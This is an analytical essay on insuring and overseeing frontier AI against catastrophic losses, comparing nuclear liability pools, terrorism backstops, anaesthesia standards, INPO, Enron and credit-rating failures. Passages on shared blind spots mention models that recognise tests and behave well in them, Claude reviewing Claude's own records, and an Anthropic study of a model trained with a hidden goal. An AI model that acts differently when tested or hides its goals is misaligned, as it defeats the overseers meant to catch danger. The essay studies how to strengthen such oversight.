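In May 2026 the law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that people had exaggerated the insurance problem. They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that if they are right, a government backstop would cost nothing because it would never have to pay. But developers and insurers may take less care once the government promises to pay, even if no claim comes. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about faulty chatbots, but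 even if the market grew as fast as Trout and colleagues hope, it would cover only a tiny part of a $2 trillion loss.

Anthropic described this gap in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it published on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's warning that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

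Companies list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus because investors may sue over one they left out, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about what insurance is available, since the company knows what insurers have offered it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. Anthropic could afford the settlement because it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but at that rate $2 trillion is about sixty years of revenue.

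### The nuclear model

American nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover reactors at any price the utilities could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers. The plant's own insurers pay the first $500 million. If that isn't enough, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute. Trout and colleagues put this industry layer at about $13 billion. Since a 2023 inflation adjustment, the limit has been about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for some 95 reactors. The act caps what the industry owes and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for losses above the cap. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the final layer, but the act sets aside no fixed sum for victims of an accident at a large plant.

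The industry layer gives each utility a reason to worry about the others' reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout credits the institute's success to peer pressure, fear of losing the public's trust and the constant threat of regulation, as well as the utilities' financial stake in each other's safety.

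Moral hazard returns above the cap, because the utilities would owe nothing more unless Congress changed the law. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost roughly ten times what the American insurers and utilities would together have to pay for such an accident.

Trout would apply much of this system to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and victims could not sue anyone else. Legislators would cap the damages and make the developer insure against them. Insurers could commit more money to the developer's policy if they knew the same accident would not also produce claims against its cloud company and customers. But those customers would have less reason to supervise their AI agents, unless the developer's contracts made them share the cost.

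Trout argues that a legal cap on liability need not encourage carelessness. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so he expects a cap well above the company's worth, backed by insurance, to make it more careful than it is now. He doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. This reasoning fits a start-up better than the developer worth $400 billion. A $200 billion cap would halve what that developer could lose and cut its average yearly loss from $400 million to $200 million. A cap well above its worth would be far higher than any insurance it could buy.

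Allen doubts the comparison with nuclear power for another reason, which is that it would be harder to define which accidents an AI scheme covered. About a hundred American reactors stand in known places under one regulator, while AI models run inside millions of business processes. This objection is good for faults that spread through AI products but weaker for accidents in training and testing, which happen at a handful of companies. For those accidents, the difficulty is the size of the pool. Allen reports that Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million from insurers and tens of billions from developers for an AI version. Even $30 billion would cover only 1.5 percent of a $2 trillion loss.

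### Making rival developers pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes removing the limit on the industry's share. If a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, all the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on its apparent risk, judged by its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails, by making its competitors pay its policyholders.

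If the developer in the example has four rivals also worth $400 billion each, they would owe the remaining $1.6 trillion, which is everything they have. Each rival therefore faces an average loss of $400 million a year from this one company's risk. The developer is willing to put $400 million towards the $1 billion precaution. If each rival added $150 million, the developer could afford it, and each rival would still be $250 million better off. Friedman expects developers to make this kind of bargain by sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits, and suggests exempting them from antitrust law if necessary.

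Most of the scheme's new incentive to take care falls on the rivals. The developer at fault still loses everything before its rivals pay, so it has no new reason to be careless, though it would if they had to pay earlier. Friedman thinks earlier payment might sometimes be worthwhile, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could go to a less careful company. In that case, he would make the developer repay its rivals over time.

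Moral hazard can also return among the rivals, since each may rely on the others to do the monitoring. Friedman's formula adds to the problem because it bases a developer's share on its size, so better containment would not reduce that share. Rich companies would also bear much of the cost of a poor competitor's accident. Google would then have good reason to object to a reckless start-up, but it could use the same argument against one that was merely successful.

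A disaster that turned the public against AI would also reduce the value of all five companies at once, so the four remaining companies might be unable to raise anything like $1.6 trillion when victims needed it. Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends on courts finding the first developer liable.

### Government backstops

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three tiers of public and private cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for smaller, recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest ones. Private insurers would have a reason to check developers, and developers would have a reason to check each other over routine accidents. But taxpayers would pay for major accidents, whereas nuclear utilities share the cost of one another's. Developers would therefore have the least reason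 to check each other over the most dangerous risks. The government could partly make up for this through careful inspection, since Stetler would set conditions for joining the scheme.

The United States already has a government backstop for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover. Congress created the backstop in 2002. An insurer now pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that, until all insurers' combined losses reach $100 billion in a year.

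If a similar programme covered AI, an insurer with $10 billion in such premiums would pay $11.6 billion of a $50 billion claim, and the government would pay $38.4 billion. If the chance of that claim were 0.1 percent a year, the insurer's average yearly cost would fall from $50 million to about $12 million. The insurer would be more willing to sell the policy but would have much less reason to inspect the developer. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for the terrorism backstop, although it can recover some money later through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a subsidy, cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard, and prefer the nuclear model.

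Their best argument for some kind of backstop is that it could prevent much of the lost output that follows an accident, even if it did nothing to prevent the accident itself. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars in output if insurers suddenly withdrew and businesses stopped using AI.

The government could charge developers for its promise. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes a fee that depends on each developer's risk and would fund safety research. For the $1.6 trillion that the developer in the example can't pay, a fair fee would be $1.6 billion a year. If the precaution reduced the fee to zero, the developer would save $2 billion by spending $1 billion. Trout prefers the fee to Weil's punitive damages for near misses because it would lead to fewer lawsuits and make it clearer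 to developers which risks to reduce.

Officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they wouldn't need to be exact. In this example, any estimate above about 0.04 percent would make the precaution worth taking. Moral hazard would return if developers lobbied the fee down, or if careless developers paid no more than careful ones. Governments tend to rescue people after disasters whether or not they have promised to. If taxpayers will bear the loss anyway, it is better to charge developers beforehand.

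### Harms that no payment reaches

Some catastrophes would be too large for any of these schemes to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is eight times the combined assets of the five developers in the example. A government could borrow more than the developers could, but money only helps victims if they can buy what they need with it, and they could not buy medical care if a worse pandemic overwhelmed hospitals everywhere.

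Money can't compensate the dead. Courts award damages to their relatives, which can support a family, but a disaster that killed whole families would leave fewer people to claim. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, it would be very unlikely to let its citizens sue over their lost freedom.

Liability also gives a developer no reason to make a ruinous disaster smaller. Another precaution that would reduce the damage from $2 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $1 billion a year to society on average, but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. Human extinction would cost its shareholders the same $400 billion, and nobody would be left to sue or pay a claim.

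The government could still charge a fee for the risk of extinction, because it would collect the money before anything happened. But officials would have to put a price on everyone's life. Even at $1 million a person, far less than American agencies normally use, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing eight billion people would justify a fee of $800 billion a year. No developer could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban, which a regulator could impose more simply by refusing permission for the work.

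## Whether several checks are safer than one

Nobody can fully pay for the largest harms, so overseers have to catch dangers beforehand, and each will sometimes miss one. Suppose a licensing board, an insurer and a verifier each examine new models, any of them can stop a release, and each misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), fewer than a single very good check would miss.

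Suppose that half of each body's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. They might all rely on a test that some models recognise and behave well in. That blind spot hides 10 percent of dangerous models from all three. Unrelated mistakes add about 0.1 percent, so together the three bodies miss about 10 percent, more than twelve times as many as if all their mistakes were unrelated.

A fourth body with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would miss the same 10 percent of dangerous models. A much worse body that missed half of all dangerous models, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the share that all four miss to about 5 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar point about technical methods for keeping AI safe. If ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all ten fail together once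 in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they fail one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different circumstances from the others. They compared seven existing methods and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared.

Engineers call such events common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975. Engineers often estimate what share of failures has a common cause by using a checklist about a system's design and operation. That share is one half in the example above, but nobody knows what it is for the overseers of AI.

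### What the overseers of frontier AI have in common

If a regulator, an insurer and a court all miss the same problem, the most likely reason is that they relied on the developer's own records. They ask different questions, but they direct most of their questions to the same company. Anthropic overlooked one set of test records when it searched them in July 2026, so any outsider relying on that search would also have missed the January break-in.

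Overseers may also depend on the same evaluators. An insurer might base its premium on METR's tests, a regulator might read METR's report, and a judge might hear a METR researcher as an expert witness. All three decisions would then rest largely on one set of experiments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, so new overseers will have few alternatives. It suggests that AI companies pay for testing tools that every evaluator can use, and that the standards be funded from outside the industry. Common tools would make results easier to compare, but a flaw in them would mislead everyone at once. Evaluators could share tools and also each design some of their own tests.

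The pool of experts is also small. Most people who understand frontier training learned it at a few companies, and an engineer from one of them may later work for a verifier or a regulator. She brings knowledge her new employer needs, but she may also bring her old colleagues' assumptions about which failures are too unlikely to test for.

AI models increasingly do the checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that AI models write, defend and test, cites research showing that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million suspicious records of Claude's behaviour. People could not have read so many, but a second reading by another company's model would have been a more independent check.

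### Who can stop a release

The 0.8 percent figure holds only if each body can stop a release. Many plans for private verifiers and insurers instead let the developer choose among several, so it needs only one approval. The table compares these rules for three bodies that each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly reject 5 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models released, if misses are unrelated | Dangerous models released, if half of the misses are shared | Safe models blocked, if errors are unrelated |
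|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three can stop a release | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| The developer needs one approval from any of three | 48.8% | 36.8% | 0.01% |

A developer that can apply to three bodies in turn until one approves will release more than twice as many dangerous models as it would under a single overseer. If the bodies share a blind spot, this is a little less harmful, but only because they disagree less often.

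Giving everyone a veto also blocks about one safe model in seven. That may be too many for tools that read medical scans, because patients would lose useful products, and hospitals could stop using a bad one. Giving everyone a veto is easier to justify before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, because nobody can take the weights back.

Real systems will probably mix these rules. Suppose the developer can choose among three insurers and among three verifiers, but must also satisfy one regulator. If their misses are unrelated, 48.8 percent of dangerous models get past the insurers, 48.8 percent of those get past the verifiers, and the regulator misses 20 percent of the models that pass both. About 4.8 percent reach the public, which is six times as many as with three bodies the developer can't choose, but far fewer than the 20 percent that would get past the regulator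 alone. Competition among verifiers is therefore tolerable if the developer must also pass a check that it did not choose.

An evaluator without a veto may add much less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which the US government's testing centre would have to evaluate models before their release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would in effect approve whatever it had no time to test. The institute adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could perhaps do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

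### How one check can strengthen or weaken another

Overseers also change how the others behave, which can give each more influence than it would have alone. A professional body can define careful work, a court can use that definition as the standard of care, and an insurer can give a discount to people who follow it. Trout notes that insurers have also lobbied governments for stricter safety rules, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

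A safe harbour from lawsuits can make verification less rigorous. A developer that victims can sue wants its verifier to find weaknesses, because any that the verifier misses may lead to a lawsuit. If a certificate blocks the lawsuit, the developer mainly needs the certificate, and a less thorough verifier can supply it more cheaply. Ball's weaker version, in which courts presume that a certified developer took care but victims can prove otherwise, would reduce the incentive for rigorous verification less. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the other duties in the framework it discusses.

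Insurance can weaken the effect of liability in a similar way. If a developer runs a 1 percent risk of having to pay $1 billion in damages, removing the risk is worth $10 million to it. Once it has a policy with a $50 million deductible, removing the same risk is worth only $500,000, unless the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium. The same damages may therefore have a twentieth of the effect on the developer's decision.

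After the September 2001 attacks led American nuclear sites to add guards, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three more ways for protection to backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). An extra guard may be the thief's accomplice, guards may relax because they expect others to keep watch, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these mechanisms.

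Adding overseers could make AI less safe in three ways. Each overseer that holds a copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. An insurer may test less thoroughly because it knows a verifier has already tested the model, while the verifier assumes that the insurer would refuse a dangerous client. And a developer with several approvals may feel free to give its AI agents more access than it would have dared to on its own judgement.

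### Anaesthesia in the 1980s

American anaesthesia is the most encouraging case, because doctors, courts and insurers each supplied something that the others lacked. In the early 1980s anaesthesiologists were about 3 percent of insured doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for injuries to patients, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999). Their premiums rose sharply, and in 1982 a television documentary about anaesthetic accidents alarmed the public.

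No single hospital saw enough severe accidents to learn from them, but insurers had files on accidents from all over the country. From the mid-1980s, volunteer anaesthesiologists visited insurers' offices to review closed claims. The files held medical records, sworn testimony and experts' opinions. The reviewers recorded what had gone wrong but left out the names of patients, doctors and hospitals. By 1999 they had analysed more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

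The first 900 files contained a pattern that no one doctor could have noticed. In 14 cases, the hearts of young, healthy patients had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. All 14 died or suffered permanent brain damage, although doctors had responded in the accepted way. Cheney and his colleagues advised giving adrenaline earlier. The files also showed that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems, some of them caused by doctors putting a tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe.

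Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted compulsory rules for monitoring patients under anaesthesia in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) approved national ones in October 1986. An anaesthesiologist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, which some had not been doing. She had to check the patient's breathing and circulation continually, and an alarm had to sound if the ventilator came loose. At first the ASA only encouraged pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, because not every hospital had one. It required them from 1989.

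The ASA deliberately called these rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) explains that a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient was sure to lose a malpractice case. The profession had written the rules, and the threat of a lawsuit gave even reluctant members a reason to follow them.

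Insurers then rewarded compliance. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, describes an agreement in Massachusetts that gave anaesthesiologists discounts of 15 to 20 percent for following the standards and using the new monitors. A doctor-owned insurer in Kansas offered 25 percent, and one in Louisiana required oximeters. The Massachusetts insurer had been receiving six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received none from January 1988 to March 1989 and two in the following eleven months.

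At Harvard, insurance premiums fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. John Eichhorn, who led the committee that wrote Harvard's rules, takes this as some evidence that accidents had become rarer and milder, since insurers would not cut prices without a financial reason. He also reports that catastrophic accidents at the Harvard hospitals fell more than fivefold, to almost none. But he is judging his own reform, and much else changed in the same years.

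The effect on deaths is harder to establish. Death and brain damage made up 56 percent of the claims from the 1970s and 31 percent of those from the early 1990s, but Cheney warns that a rise in minor claims could produce the same pattern. He could not calculate a rate because nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given. According to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, randomised trials found that oximeters reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 percent but had no significant effect on deaths, which were too rare for trials of that size to detect a difference. The LSU Law Center concludes that nobody can separate the causes of the fall in payments or prove that deaths and injuries declined. There is good evidence that the checks changed what doctors did and what insurers paid, but weaker evidence that they saved a particular number of lives.

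Frontier AI developers could adopt a rule as simple as the one that anaesthetists stay in the room, which did not require anyone to understand how anaesthetics act on the brain. For example, a professional body could forbid engineers to leave agents running unattended in security tests, and courts and insurers could enforce that rule without settling how to make a model safe.

The rest of the anaesthesia example is harder to copy for frontier AI. Anaesthetic injuries happened one at a time and resembled each other, so doctors learned where to look from thousands of claims. No instrument measures a model's intentions the way an oximeter measures oxygen. A claim also usually took about five years to close and reach Cheney's database, and a frontier developer would replace its models many times in that period.

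### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. The utilities already shared the cost of one another's largest accidents.

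INPO sends experienced operators, some of them from other utilities, to examine each plant. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, quotes an account of a five-to-six-week inspection in which the team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks at the site and then reviews its findings. INPO reports to the utility's chief executive and keeps the details from the public, which makes managers more willing to admit mistakes but leaves outsiders unable to judge the inspectors.

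INPO has sometimes been severe, as it was with the utility whose chief executive lost his job, even though its board consists of senior executives from the companies it inspects, a weakness it seems to share with other industry bodies. It was backed by other authorities, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut a plant down. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. If he is right, membership was hardly voluntary, though he regards INPO as pure self-regulation.

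INPO reports in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels, and that most plants now go a whole year without an automatic emergency shutdown. No American reactor has melted down since 1979. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so INPO isn't responsible for all of the improvement.

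The overseers' closeness worried some politicians. In 1990 two members of Congress asked the GAO, the government's auditor, to examine the relationship, which led to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio later got past all of the overseers. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water.

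The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The NRC, INPO and the insurers all had access to the plant during the years the acid was spreading, and none of them stopped it. All three relied on what the company told them. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and it paid $28 million. In a 2004 report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the auditors told the NRC to deal with the plant's problems "more aggressively and comprehensively".

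Frontier developers resemble nuclear utilities in that they are few, the public may blame all of them for one company's accident, and engineers at one could understand another's mistakes. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry-led initiatives can apply developers' expertise to new risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an existing industry body, and every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's company belonged to it when Lawfare described it. It lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight.

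These gaps matter because INPO worked alongside a regulator and never replaced it. Claims Journal (2010) reports that Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the White House commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, wanted a similar body for offshore drilling only in addition to strong federal regulation. Nuclear utilities also had less reason to keep secrets from each other than frontier developers do. Most had a local monopoly in 1979, so a safer reactor in Ohio took no customers from a utility in Georgia. A frontier developer that teaches a rival how to control AI agents may help that rival overtake it.

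### Enron's auditors and the rating agencies

The American energy company Enron hid debts and inflated its profits for years despite having many overseers, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and employed licensed professionals. Enron's board had an audit committee, outside lawyers examined some of its deals, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could review its accounts. The main credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, rated Enron a sound investment until four days before the bankruptcy.

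Most of these overseers relied on accounts that Andersen had approved. Andersen depended on Enron for income, earning about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen removed him from work on its accounts. His professional licence did not protect his role, because Andersen could satisfy Enron by giving the work to someone else. The Dublin proposal's ban on dismissing an engineer for doing her duty would not have protected his role either, since he kept his job.

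Peer review failed too. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a routine review by a competitor, Deloitte & Touche. Accounting firms reviewed each other much as nuclear operators did, but unlike those operators, Deloitte did not have to pay for the mistakes of the firm it reviewed.

The law scholar John Coffee argued in 2002 that auditors had grown less careful partly because they had less to fear from lawsuits. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue people who had merely assisted a securities fraud. The next year, Congress made securities fraud lawsuits harder to bring and limited how much of the loss an auditor might have to pay. These changes weakened one check on auditors while they were earning more from consulting for the same clients, which gave them another reason to be lenient. Coffee's explanation doesn't prove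 that the legal changes caused the Enron scandal, but legislators would take a similar risk if they gave AI verifiers immunity from lawsuits.

Andersen lost its clients and gave up its auditing licences in August 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse left four very large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting it on trial, and many people thought the prosecutors were afraid to reduce four firms to three. A government with only a few AI verifiers would face the same temptation to settle.

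The rating agencies made a larger mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could approach another. The agencies' models relied on data from years when American house prices mostly rose, and greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if prices fell across the country. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

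Overseers who might have corrected the rating agencies relied on their ratings instead. Banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many pension funds could buy only those. The bond insurers MBIA and Ambac had promised to cover losses on such securities, as had the insurance company AIG, which the government had to rescue in September 2008. These insurers had their own money at stake, but like the agencies they misjudged what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. This is the strongest historical evidence against assuming that an insurer will be careful because it has to pay.

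Lawsuits against the credit rating agencies led to settlements only years after the 2008 financial crisis. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle claims by the federal government and several states.

Frontier AI has much in common with both cases. Developers often choose their checkers and control the records, there are few checkers, and other overseers would like a simple certificate to rely on. If a law gave certified models cheaper insurance, easier government contracts and protection in court, a single wrong certificate could make several checks fail at once. Evaluators also lack data on escaped AI agents comparable to the decades of data rating agencies had on ordinary home loans.

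### How independent checks come to depend on each other

In *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel ask why polycentric systems that start well may later work badly. They look for causes inside the system as well as outside shocks such as a hostile government. The features that make polycentric governance attractive can also weaken it. For example, people may create a new body for each new problem without waiting for a central authority, but after many such additions it is hard for anyone to understand the whole system or say who is responsible when it fails.

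Oversight by many bodies also favours the richest participants, who can best afford to keep up with them all. A company that wins a small concession from one body can use it as a precedent with the next. Each concession may not look alarming on its own, and no single body is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

This process could affect AI oversight even if every body began with its own staff and methods. To save money, an insurer might accept a verifier's report instead of running its own tests. The verifier might hire from the developers, and a court might treat the verifier's usual practice as the standard of care. After a few years the country would still formally have four overseers, but three of them would mostly repeat the fourth's opinion. The opposite danger is that the overseers diverge so much that they give developers contradictory orders, and companies learn to play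 them off against each other.

A public authority could test whether verifiers share blind spots by giving them models with planted flaws. Suppose three verifiers each examine the same 100 models and each misses the flaws in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three should miss the same model about once. If all three miss the same ten, they share a blind spot, and the authority should look for a verifier that works differently before it pays for a fourth of the same kind.

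In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. If a country's verifiers all had only the fourth team's access, hiring more of them might not help.

Planted flaws can't reveal a blind spot that overseers share with the people who plant them. The authority could reduce that risk by inviting outsiders, including people who have never worked for a frontier developer, to design some of the flaws. It could also study real incidents and record which overseers had the relevant evidence, which noticed the danger, and which had relied on someone else to look.
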